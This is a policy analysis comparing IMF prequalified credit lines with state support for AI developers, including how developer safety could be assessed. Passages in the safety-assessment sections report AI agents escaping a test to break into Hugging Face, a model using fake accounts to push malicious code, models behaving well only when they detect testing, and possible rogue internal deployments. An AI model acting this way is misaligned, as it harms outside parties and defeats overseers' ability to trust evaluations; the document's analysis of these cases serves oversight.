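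In Mimir and Onder's model, grace periods that help a country through a crisis can slightly raise its debt and borrowing costs in the long run, unless the country also enforces fiscal rules. The model covers credit lines that countries draw on, so it applies less directly to lines that stay unused.

There are also few countries to study, since only nine had held an FCL, a PLL or the PLL's predecessor by September 2023. A statistical comparison might detect a large change in their behaviour, but it would probably miss a moderate one.

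### Moral hazard from ordinary IMF loans

There is more research on ordinary IMF borrowers. Maurini reports that Dreher and Walter found that IMF involvement reduced the probability of a currency crisis, and that Papi and co-authors found that countries with non-concessional IMF programmes were less likely to have a banking crisis. Barro and Lee found no significant effect of IMF lending on government consumption, but did find slower growth. Balima and Sy, two IMF economists, found in 2021 that debt and deficits fell relative to GDP during IMF programmes.

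These results count against the idea that IMF lending generally makes borrowers reckless. But they are indirect, because ordinary programmes come with conditions, which often require a government to cut its deficit. They also provide little evidence about the risks a country took before its programme, the ones prequalification should discourage.

Borrowing costs are not a reliable sign of this earlier behaviour because, as Jeanne and Zettelmeyer argued, investors would charge a country less in response to either harmless insurance or an expected bailout. The lower spreads that Lisi and others found after new FCLs therefore benefit the borrowers, but they do not show whether moral hazard has increased.

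Comparing borrowers is somewhat more informative. Chahine and colleagues describe a study by Terrence Chapman and co-authors of IMF crisis lending from 1992 to 2002. Larger loans and more conditions generally went with lower bond yields, but the pattern reversed for countries important to US foreign policy. Chapman and co-authors infer that investors expected the IMF to enforce its conditions less strictly in those countries. If so, investors discounted the IMF's approval where they suspected political favouritism. They could do the same with the FCL, since Essers and Ide found a link between its first users and US interests.

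## What state support could AI developers receive, and on what conditions?

Investors in government debt have long had to guess whether the IMF would rescue a country that its largest members cared about. In November 2025, investors in AI faced a similar question about whether the US government would back the debts of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

### The dispute over a federal backstop

On 5 November Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company hoped banks, private equity firms and perhaps governments would help finance its chips and data centres. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI walks back statement it wants a government backstop*, she expected a guarantee to make borrowing cheaper and raise the loan-to-value ratio, the share of an asset's price that a company can borrow. She replied "Exactly" when the interviewer asked whether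 she meant a federal backstop for chip investment.

As in the banker example, a guarantee that lets a company borrow a larger share of its costs makes it more tempting to take risks. It would also make a sound data centre cheaper to build, which is presumably what Friar intended.

She withdrew the remark that evening, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had "muddied the point" (Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*). The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025) also quotes him saying that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad business decisions.

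David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, announced that there would be "no federal bailout for AI" (Tangermann, in *No Bailouts*). He argued that if one company failed, others would take its place. On 7 November unnamed officials confirmed that the administration was not considering a bailout, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

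Sacks's argument is convincing if a single developer fails through its own mistakes, but much weaker in a general market fall, when the rivals that should take its place are also short of money. *After the AI Crash* (2026) puts the planned capital spending of five large technology companies at about $700 billion in 2026, so a sudden stop would also hurt many suppliers and lenders. The IMF relaxed its rule on very large loans under similar pressure in 2010, when refusing Greece a loan threatened other countries.

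OpenAI had already asked for public help in other forms. The Office of Senator Warren (2026) lists a March 2025 letter seeking tax credits, loans and other support for companies building AI infrastructure, and an October letter asking the government to extend a semiconductor tax credit to the wider AI supply chain. Altman's denial covered only guarantees for OpenAI's own data centres. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee suggested that OpenAI might be deliberately entangling itself with the government and the economy to make a rescue unavoidable. This claim about motives is speculative, but a company can become hard for the government to abandon even without intending to.

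### From guarantees to shares

By July 2026, Nvidia was reportedly considering a guarantee for $250 billion of OpenAI's debt on a data centre campus in Ohio, along with $350 billion of chip financing (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt*). Critics called the structure circular. A private guarantee might spare taxpayers at first, but OpenAI's failure would then damage Nvidia, giving the government another reason to step in.

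Public discussion in the US had meanwhile moved from guarantees to ownership. Officials held preliminary talks with AI executives about companies voluntarily giving shares to the government, with the returns going to the public, perhaps as household dividends (Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). Senator Bernie Sanders proposed 50 percent public ownership, which would let the government block decisions that could harm Americans. Sacks, by then out of office, warned that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and give the state dangerous control over information.

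In an interview on 28 September, Trump ruled out nationalising the leading AI developers but said "I might" when asked about taking shares in them, as the government had done with the chipmaker Intel. OpenAI had reportedly offered a 5 percent stake in July. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and the administration both denied having discussed a stake in Anthropic (Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

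A developer receives no money for shares it gives away this way, so they are not support. They could still make investors less likely to believe that the government would refuse a rescue, because a government that owned part of a developer would lose money if the developer failed and would have a financial interest in judging it sound.

Revolving Door Project's *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026), issued on 20 November, urged Democrats to reject public funds for the industry under any circumstances. If creditors believed a promise never to rescue AI developers, it would discourage reckless lending more than any prequalification test could. But a party's promise does not bind the government in office when a crisis comes.

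### What developers already receive

AI developers and the companies that build for them get substantial public help without a bailout. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* lists tax credits for data centres, direct investment, help with foreign sales, faster government adoption of AI and a $1 billion loan to reopen a nuclear plant. The institute opposes a bailout, and many people would call some of these measures ordinary industrial policy. Roll Call describes a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats without breaking competition rules.

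| Kind of support | Position in 2026 | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Loans and guarantees | US officials have refused a backstop for developers; the nuclear loan helps to power Microsoft's data centres | Those of the project being financed |
| Equity | Talks about shares for the government, but no agreed stake in OpenAI or Anthropic by October | None settled |
| Purchase contracts | Available; in 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each | Deliver the work on the customer's terms |
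| Computing power | The European Union lets start-ups apply to use public supercomputers; the largest developers buy or build their own | A suitable project |
| Help with security | Legal protection for sharing threat information, open to companies in general | Share the information in the permitted way |
| Protection from liability | Proposed in Congress for some uses of AI, but refused by the Treasury Secretary as a general shield | In the main bill, publish information about the model |

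Most of these conditions apply to a particular project or sale. A tax credit for a data centre, for example, is worth the same to a developer however careful the company is. A benefit that depended on the whole company's past conduct would most resemble an IMF entry test. Legislators have come closest to proposing such a benefit in the form of liability protection.

Public computing power is also of limited use to a frontier developer. OpenAI's planned Ohio campus would use 10 gigawatts, far more than any public supercomputer. Such a company is more likely to need money to keep paying for machines it has already ordered.

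### Three kinds of crisis

An AI developer could need help because investors have stopped funding the industry, because someone has attacked the developer or stolen its models, or because one of its models has caused serious harm. The IMF designed its Flexible Credit Line (FCL) for well-run countries hit by shocks from abroad, so its design suits some of these crises better than others.

A loss of funding when markets fall is the closest match to the crises that IMF credit lines cover. A developer might have enough customers to repay its debts over five years but need to renew a large loan in a month when nobody will lend to any AI company. A temporary loan could save a sound business, just as an IMF loan can save a sound investment in Jeanne and Zettelmeyer's model. The developer did not cause the market fall, although it chose how much to borrow. As an entry test, the state could check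 the developer's debts and cash in advance, as the IMF checks a country's debt and reserves.

An attack or theft is also someone else's doing. A foreign intelligence service might copy a developer's model, or hackers might shut down its data centres. Good security makes this less likely, so the state would want to check the developer's security beforehand. A loan would help restore services but could not undo the theft of a model, and technical help from the state might be more useful.

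Harm caused by a developer's own model is different from an outside shock, as an incident in July 2026 shows. To pass a test, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped from it and broke into the database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) describes an interview in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called this the responsibility of OpenAI's management. A scheme that insured companies against outside shocks could reasonably have helped Hugging Face, which was attacked from outside, while giving OpenAI nothing.

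One reason to treat the two companies differently is that a developer decides how to train, test and release a model, so it has far more control over this risk than over the mood of investors. Insurers also care about this control. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) draws on a standard list of criteria for insurable risks, including whether losses occur by chance and whether cover would encourage bad behaviour.

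The kind of crisis also affects how far the state can trust its earlier assessment. A fall in share prices across the industry is little evidence that one developer was badly run, so an assessment made six months before may still hold. If the developer's own model has just broken into another company's systems, the assessors probably missed something. If the state then paid out automatically, as the IMF does under an FCL, it would skip a new assessment when it most needed one.

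A credit line would also help the wrong party. The victims of a harmful model need compensation, and a loan to the developer only gives it more time to pay them. If the damage exceeds everything the developer will ever earn, it cannot repay the loan.

A real crisis may not fit just one of these categories. Thieves could use a stolen model to cause harm, or an accident could frighten investors away from the whole industry. The developer that caused the accident would then lose its funding along with competitors that had done nothing wrong. The state would have to decide whether its support should depend on the cause of the crisis. The IMF considered the cause under the Contingent Credit Line but not under the FCL. A state supporting AI developers would find it harder to ignore the cause, because it might pay for accidents that the developers could have prevented.

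### Immunity for developers who disclose

The US RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, offers a benefit for conditions met in advance. It would protect a developer from civil lawsuits over errors its AI makes when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client. Suppose a hospital doctor relies on an AI tool that overlooks a tumour. The patient could not successfully sue the developer if it had met the conditions in the U.S. Senate's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025):

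- Before releasing the tool, it published a model card, which describes the training data, tests, intended uses, limits and safeguards.
- It also published the model specification, the instructions that shape how the model behaves, leaving out only trade secrets unrelated to safety and justifying each omission in writing.
- It gave professionals clear information about the tool's known limits and failures.

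The immunity would not cover recklessness, wilful misconduct or fraud. The developer would also have to publish updated documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a significant new way in which the tool can fail. If it missed the deadline, it would lose immunity for later harm that resulted from the missing update, but would stay protected against unrelated claims. This penalty would be milder than the one under the FCL's mid-term review, which led to Colombia losing access to its whole credit line.

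The bill resembles prequalification because the developer has to act before anyone is hurt. But no official checks in advance that the developer has qualified. A court would decide that only after a patient sued, so the developer could not be sure of its protection beforehand. The conditions also reward disclosure more than safety, since a developer could meet them by honestly publishing a mediocre safety record. Disclosure may be enough for a professional who can read the documents and choose another tool. It does nothing for people like Hugging Face's customers, who never chose to use OpenAI's agents, and the bill would not cover that sort of harm.

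The bill has not become law, though its text set a start date of 1 December 2025. PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview* shows no progress since the bill was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee.

Under California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, private bodies approved by the state would certify AI developers, and certification would strengthen a developer's defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. This is closer to the IMF's method, since certifiers examine the developer before it receives the benefit. But if developers can choose their certifier, certifiers may compete by being lenient.

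The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, also relies on private assessors but makes independent assessments compulsory for the largest developers. Fathom, which supports the bill, says the government could revoke the licence of an assessor whose work proved unreliable. An earlier draft gave the assessors themselves a liability shield, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. OpenAI has endorsed mandatory outside reviews (CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). But as of mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

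Political support for immunity seems to be weakening. Bessent said in September that the government would not give AI companies a "liability shield" while their own staff warned of catastrophe. Senators were discussing a legal duty for developers to take reasonable steps against harm, and the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they had taken them (Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026)). In October a House Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

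### The state as insurer of last resort

Even if the state refuses to grant AI developers immunity, a model could cause more damage than its developer can pay for. The threat of a lawsuit means little to a company that would already be bankrupt. The US has dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power since 1957, when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes the act's three layers of coverage. Ordinary insurers cover about the first $500 million of damage, the nuclear industry collectively pays for roughly the next $13 billion, and the government pays the rest. After a $20 billion accident, the government would pay about $6.5 billion. Because every operator has to contribute after a large accident, each has a reason to care about safety at the others' plants.

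The paper recommends something similar for AI. A government that promises cover in advance can ask for something in return, such as better security, more transparency or regular payments. The paper also notes that the nuclear scheme has earned the government a modest profit, but this is weak evidence that the price is right, since no US accident has yet been large enough to reach the government's layer of cover.

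In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) criticises the nuclear scheme's pricing. The government charged each plant according to its maximum power output, so an operator could not lower the fee by running it more safely. Trout proposes that AI developers pay a fee based on risk each time they train a model above a certain size. The government would cover disasters too large for private insurers. Participation would be compulsory, because he believes no government can convincingly promise to let a critical industry fail or leave disaster victims without help.

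In the banker example, the safe project would again be the better choice if the government charged each banker exactly what the guarantee was worth to him (0.045 for the safe project and 0.270 for the risky one). This would work even if everyone expected a rescue, whereas prequalification fails in that case. Because the IMF charges uniform rates, it has to rely on conditions.

Disasters that have never happened are hard to price. Trout would survey experts, including the developers, using the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert answers a question and also predicts how others will answer. An answer scores higher if it is more common than the group predicted. In the usual formula, the main part of the score is the logarithm of the ratio of the actual share to the predicted share. If 30 percent of experts put the risk of a disaster at 1 in 100, and the group expected only 15 percent to do so,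 each of them scores ln 2, or about 0.69. People who hold a view tend to think it is more common than other people do, so answering honestly is usually the best strategy.

A developer would still have a reason to understate the risk, since a lower estimate would reduce its fee. Trout suggests paying large rewards for good answers, ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee, and ensuring that most of the experts are independent. These measures deal with lying better than with ignorance. The method rewards answers that are surprisingly popular, so it can reward experts for a mistake that most of them share.

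This approach could also repeat the nuclear scheme's error. Trout's sample question is about how likely a disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of computing power. Unless other questions distinguish careful developers from careless ones, a developer could lower its fee only by training smaller models. To set fees that reflect this difference, the state would need to know how safe each developer is, which an entry test would also have to establish.

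The fees would help pay for safety research through quadratic financing, which gives the largest public contribution to projects with many private backers. The standard formula takes the square root of each contribution, adds the roots and squares the sum to get the project's total funding. If one developer gives a project $4 million, the government adds nothing. If four developers give $1 million each, the government adds $12 million, for a total of $16 million. Most of the support would go to research that several competitors consider useful. Competitors could also agree to fund each other's projects just to collect the public money, so Trout would add safeguards against this.

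Trout acknowledges that a government could not pay for a catastrophe that destroyed it too, so for existential risks the fee is a tax on danger, not a source of compensation. For smaller disasters, *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that state-backed compensation may let companies keep the profits while the public bears the losses. It finds that few scholars favour full state funding, except where a government is closely involved in the risky activity or benefits directly from it. A government that accepted shares in AI developers would come closer to that exception.

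## Can an AI developer's safety be judged well enough to prequalify it?

A state needs to know how safe each AI developer is, whether it charges developers for its backing or sets them an entry test. The IMF has an easier task with countries. Its staff can compare Chile with Morocco because both publish figures under a common data standard, and they can learn from yearly reviews and decades of currency crises. Countries can publish false figures, as Greece did about its deficit before 2010, but investors and outside statisticians have a chance to notice.

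An assessor of AI developers has much less to go on. Each developer largely decides how to measure its risks and what result would count as a warning. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. She adds that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Cotra works for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, but was giving her own view. Assessors also have no series of AI catastrophes from which to work out a safe threshold.

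### Accepting the conclusion but not the evidence

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the closest thing so far to an IMF assessment of an AI company. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the models the company had on 15 July. Part of it concerns misalignment, where a model behaves in ways its developer did not intend. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities they could hide, that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, and that a model is very unlikely to be severely misaligned throughout without the company knowing. It considers its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to limit the harm if this last claim is wrong. Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment as low, up from very low in its previous report, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's account of the 186-page report.

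Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

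That reason for agreeing is a problem for prequalification. A country with low debt will probably still have fairly low debt next year, but every frontier developer is trying to make its models more capable, so a developer that is safe because its models are weak expects to lose that protection.

METR based this review only on the internal version of Anthropic's report and describes the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed passages from it but did neither. However, Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version of its report, and those examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

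A deeper assessment, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), followed on 5 November. Anthropic shared much more non-public data for this review, which covers the danger that AI will speed up AI research itself. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but it thought the models had plausibly crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. Anthropic had revised its threshold for automated AI research since the previous report. The IMF also revises its criteria for credit lines, but the countries that apply cannot set those criteria themselves.

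METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that this time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing. But the report also notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders cannot judge whether METR chose the right one.

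METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February report arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests and because nobody had reported the model automating a key field of research.

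METR's verdict on misalignment would put Anthropic in something like the IMF's grey zone for countries whose debt is only probably sustainable. An entry test would need a rule for such cases. A state that insisted on high confidence might qualify no developer at all, while one that accepted a best guess would rely heavily on whoever made it.

### Why a model can pass a test and still be unsafe

A developer tests a model for misalignment by putting it in a situation where it could misbehave and recording what it does. This works only if the model would behave the same way in real use. OpenAI reported more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra detected it was being evaluated in the model's system card, a safety document quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026).

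An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that ten models out of 100 are dangerous, and a test catches eight of them while passing all the safe ones. Of the 92 models that pass, two are dangerous, or about 2 percent. If half of the dangerous models recognise the test and behave well during it, and the test catches four of the other five, then 96 models pass and six of them, or about 6 percent, are dangerous. If all ten recognise the test, all 100 models pass and the assessor learns nothing. The pass rate rises from 92 to 100 percent across these cases, so better scores across the industry could come with weaker evidence of safety.

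Experts already disagree about how to interpret good results. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether this was due to better training or to the newer models noticing the test. METR's main disagreement with an Anthropic report in March was also about awareness of testing, which METR (2026) thought might weaken the alignment assessment. Anthropic lists the same problem among the limitations of its August report.

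Tests can mislead in other ways too. A developer may train a model, deliberately or not, to do well on the kinds of test that assessors use. Tests also become too easy. Anthropic's best tasks for measuring whether its models could automate research no longer separated stronger models from weaker ones, so Anthropic became less confident in its rating of that risk, though it kept the rating at low.

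The uncertainty can also be unfair to a developer, because a state could refuse a careful one over an alarming result that would never have occurred in real use. According to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, the most worrying behaviour appears only in deliberately constructed stress tests, and researchers cannot fully explain it. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many studies that treat models as having human-like motives need stronger evidence before anyone bases critical safety decisions on them.

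### What developers have to disclose

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives an assessor some documents to start with. Its main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than a set amount of computing power. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law lets them remove trade secrets from what they publish if they describe and justify the removals. It does not require an independent audit.

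The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further on outside assessment. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. For the models that pose the greatest risks, signatories agree to give the EU's AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards, though the public may see only summaries. They also agree to have qualified independent evaluators test each model, unless it is similar to a model they have already shown to be safe or they have searched for suitable evaluators and found none. They must report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

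A developer can satisfy these rules without revealing much about its conduct. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that the company created a weaker framework for legal compliance with no binding provisions on the models it uses internally. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company needed the flexibility.

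An assessor would most want to look at how developers use their models internally. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concludes that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR did not think the agents could have made such a deployment hard to shut down.

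### Who assesses the developers?

The four-company study assessed developers rather than individual models, as a prequalification test would have to. But METR acknowledges making compromises to get access. Any company could withdraw before approving the use of its information, and METR would not have disclosed the withdrawal. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. These compromises were a reasonable way to get competitors to join a pilot, but a prequalification test has to distinguish developers that qualify from those that don't.

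Anthropic announced in October that a METR team would have broader access, similar to an employee's, and would publish its results (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and workspace. For the March review, by comparison, Anthropic had shown METR five passages redacted from the public text and answered more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026).

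Amodei has compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can dismiss its evaluators, while a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it assesses. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

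Payment is the more familiar threat to independence. An assessor that a company chooses and pays has a reason to please it. Anthropic accepts that evaluators should not hold shares in a company they assess or depend on it financially. METR relies on donations, which removes the direct conflict, but it still needs companies to give it access. Countries do not pay a fee for their Article IV consultations either. The main difference is that a company can end METR's assessment by withdrawing access, while IMF members have a treaty obligation to take part in theirs.

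Assessors also need employees who will talk to them. On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the July break-in at Hugging Face, and Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate independently.

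OpenAI attributed the dismissals to a breach of trust. It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the company said it had found a pattern of misconduct. OpenAI gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

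The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR. He says that talking to METR was his job. Wang wrote that OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked. Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter, they deny leaking concerns to a news site about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model. They also fear that OpenAI may use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access.

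Outsiders cannot tell from what the two sides have published whether OpenAI's dismissal of the employee was justified. The company may have had good grounds, since a company that opens its records to outsiders still has secrets to protect. But even a justified dismissal can make other employees more careful about what they tell an assessor, particularly if the company does not explain what the person did wrong.

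### Sorting the criteria

A state could divide the things it would like to know about a developer according to how well anyone can check them.

| Criterion | How well an assessor can check it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Financial reserves | Verifiable now, from audited accounts and contracts | Revenue may collapse along with the market |
| Security controls | Verifiable now, by inspecting systems and trying to break in | Attackers may find a way that the testers missed |
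| Incident reporting | Verifiable now, by comparing reports with internal records | Nobody may have noticed an incident |
| Outside access | Verifiable now, because assessors know whether they got what the developer promised | Assessors may not know what to ask for |
| Monitoring of models in use | Rests on judgment | Monitors may miss rare or unfamiliar behaviour |
| Models too weak to cause a catastrophe | Rests on judgment | The next model may be much stronger |
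| Willingness to delay a profitable release | Rests on judgment | Competition may change managers' minds |
| No hidden harmful tendencies | Nobody can verify this yet | A model may behave well only when tested |
| Safety of models not yet trained | Nobody can verify this yet | New abilities may appear suddenly |

Even the verifiable criteria require more than checking paperwork. Financial reserves are the easiest to verify. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*), and as a listed company it must publish audited accounts. But an assessor would also have to count what a developer has promised to spend. Calvin's complaints include Anthropic's deals for $500 billion of computing power, which Amodei regards as ordinary business.

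Security controls can fail for months without anyone noticing. In August, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse. Weaknesses can also lie outside the company. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes tests run in an environment that an outside partner had built. A configuration error connected the environment to the open internet, and Claude models then gained access to other organisations' real systems.

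The same case shows what checking incident reports involves. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' activity and reported three incidents in July. In August, while preparing material for METR, it discovered a set of transcripts that the search had missed and found a fourth incident in them, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or greater severity. Outside access therefore improved the reporting here before METR had published anything.

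Classifying an incident requires judgment. Anthropic wrote to Congress that the misconfiguration, rather than misaligned goals, best explained what had happened, but later withdrew from that position. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. An assessor could more easily verify the dates and the systems affected than determine which explanation mattered most.

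### Are the verifiable criteria enough to start with?

There is a good argument for starting with reserves, security, incident reporting and outside access. Failing on any of them is an important warning sign, even if passing proves little. A developer that cannot say who has access to its models should not get public support, whatever its test scores. Cotra thinks the field most needs more and better evidence about risk, published so that other scientists can judge it for themselves. Making support depend on access and honest reporting would give developers a reason to supply some of that evidence. The criteria are also fairly hard to fake, and they suit the case in which support makes most sense, that of a sound company that cannot renew its loans during a market fall.

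The objection is that the four criteria would test for good management but not for the danger that makes AI developers unusual. A rich company with excellent accounts and tight security could pass while training the most dangerous model in the world. METR accepted that Anthropic's risk was low mainly because its models were limited, and none of the criteria would show when that was no longer true. Investors might still treat a qualified developer as safe and lend it more money, which it could use to train stronger models faster.

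Counting incidents against a developer could also discourage it from looking for them. Anthropic found its fourth incident because it searched again, and a developer that had searched less would have had a cleaner record. It would be better to judge how thoroughly a developer searches and how quickly it reports, though assessing thoroughness requires the kind of judgment the criterion was supposed to avoid.

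The objection is decisive if the state wants to certify that a developer's models are safe, because nobody can do that yet. It is weaker if the state only wants to decide whether to lend to a company that has lost its funding through no fault of its own. Then audited reserves and proven security are useful evidence, and reporting and access at least make it harder to hide bad news. But the state would have to describe prequalification as a check on finances and conduct, and exclude from it any support for accidents caused by a developer's own models.

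## How could a prequalified support line for AI developers work?

Several writers want governments to reward AI developers that meet conditions in advance. The think tank IFP proposes that the US government speed up permits for data centres and help finance the power plants they need if developers commit to protecting their AI models from foreign spies. It argues that developers spend too little on security because each fears falling behind the others, and that help with energy would make the spending worthwhile. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests public funding, tax incentives or purchase commitments tied to verified levels of security. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would give companies the newest AI chips only if they joined a regulatory scheme, announced their largest training runs beforehand and shared the results of safety tests.

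These rewards are energy, contracts and chips rather than a crisis loan. The credit line described below is an inference from the IMF's experience, except where a named work proposes one of its features. It would suit a state that thinks it may one day have to support a developer and wants to settle the terms in advance. *After the AI Crash* gives a good reason to decide early: a legislature in a hurry tends to shelve any reform that takes time to work out. The paper would prefer not to bail out AI firms at all.

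### Which crises would it cover?

The line would cover a developer's loss of funding during an industry-wide market fall, but not harm caused by the developer's own models. After an outside attack, the state would offer technical help before money.

The Contingent Credit Line was too uncertain as insurance because the IMF had to judge the cause of each crisis. A state could replace much of that judgement with a published index, which might combine the interest rates on AI companies' bonds, the amount of new lending to them and their share prices. The support line would open when the index passed a level written into the contract. IMF staff build a similar index of outside pressure, though they use it to judge how large an IMF credit line should be. The AI index should leave out the applicant's own bonds and shares so that a developer could not open the line by failing.

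The index would not separate causes perfectly. Chip makers and cloud companies own parts of the developers they supply, and *After the AI Crash* warns that a small problem at one company could quickly spread to the rest. A developer whose model caused a serious accident might cause the whole market to fall and then qualify for help. The contract should therefore stop a developer from drawing on the line while assessors investigate a serious incident there. This brings back some of the uncertainty that countries disliked, but only in what should be rare cases.

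A developer could use the money to pay lenders, suppliers and staff, but it could not pay dividends, buy back shares or start training a larger model. The Flexible Credit Line (FCL) has no such limits because the IMF trusts countries with a long record of good policy, and no AI developer has a record like that. AI Now Institute's *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI* proposes a similar ban on buybacks for companies that receive federal support for data centres. It argues that the ban must be explicit because earlier industrial subsidies only gave preference to companies that avoided buybacks, which was not enough.

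### Who would assess the developers?

Assessors would judge the whole company and treat its latest model as one part of the evidence. Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends this approach for AI regulation in general. US regulators already assess banks and insurers as whole companies because risky financial products change quickly.

The first criteria would be those that somebody can check today: financial reserves, security, incident reporting and outside access. The state could also require proof of insurance covering harm to people from the developer's models. All these criteria should apply to the parent company and everything it controls, as the AI Now Institute proposes for limits on data centre subsidies. Otherwise a developer could pass the reserves test by moving its debts into a separate legal entity.

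The contract for the line should give assessors a right of access, which METR does not have. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes suitable assessors, who are independent commercial and non-profit auditors with secure access to non-public information. The state should assign and pay them so that developers cannot pick a lenient one. A separate public body would decide which applicants qualify, as the IMF's Board does, but unlike the Board, it should also see the assessments of applicants that fail.

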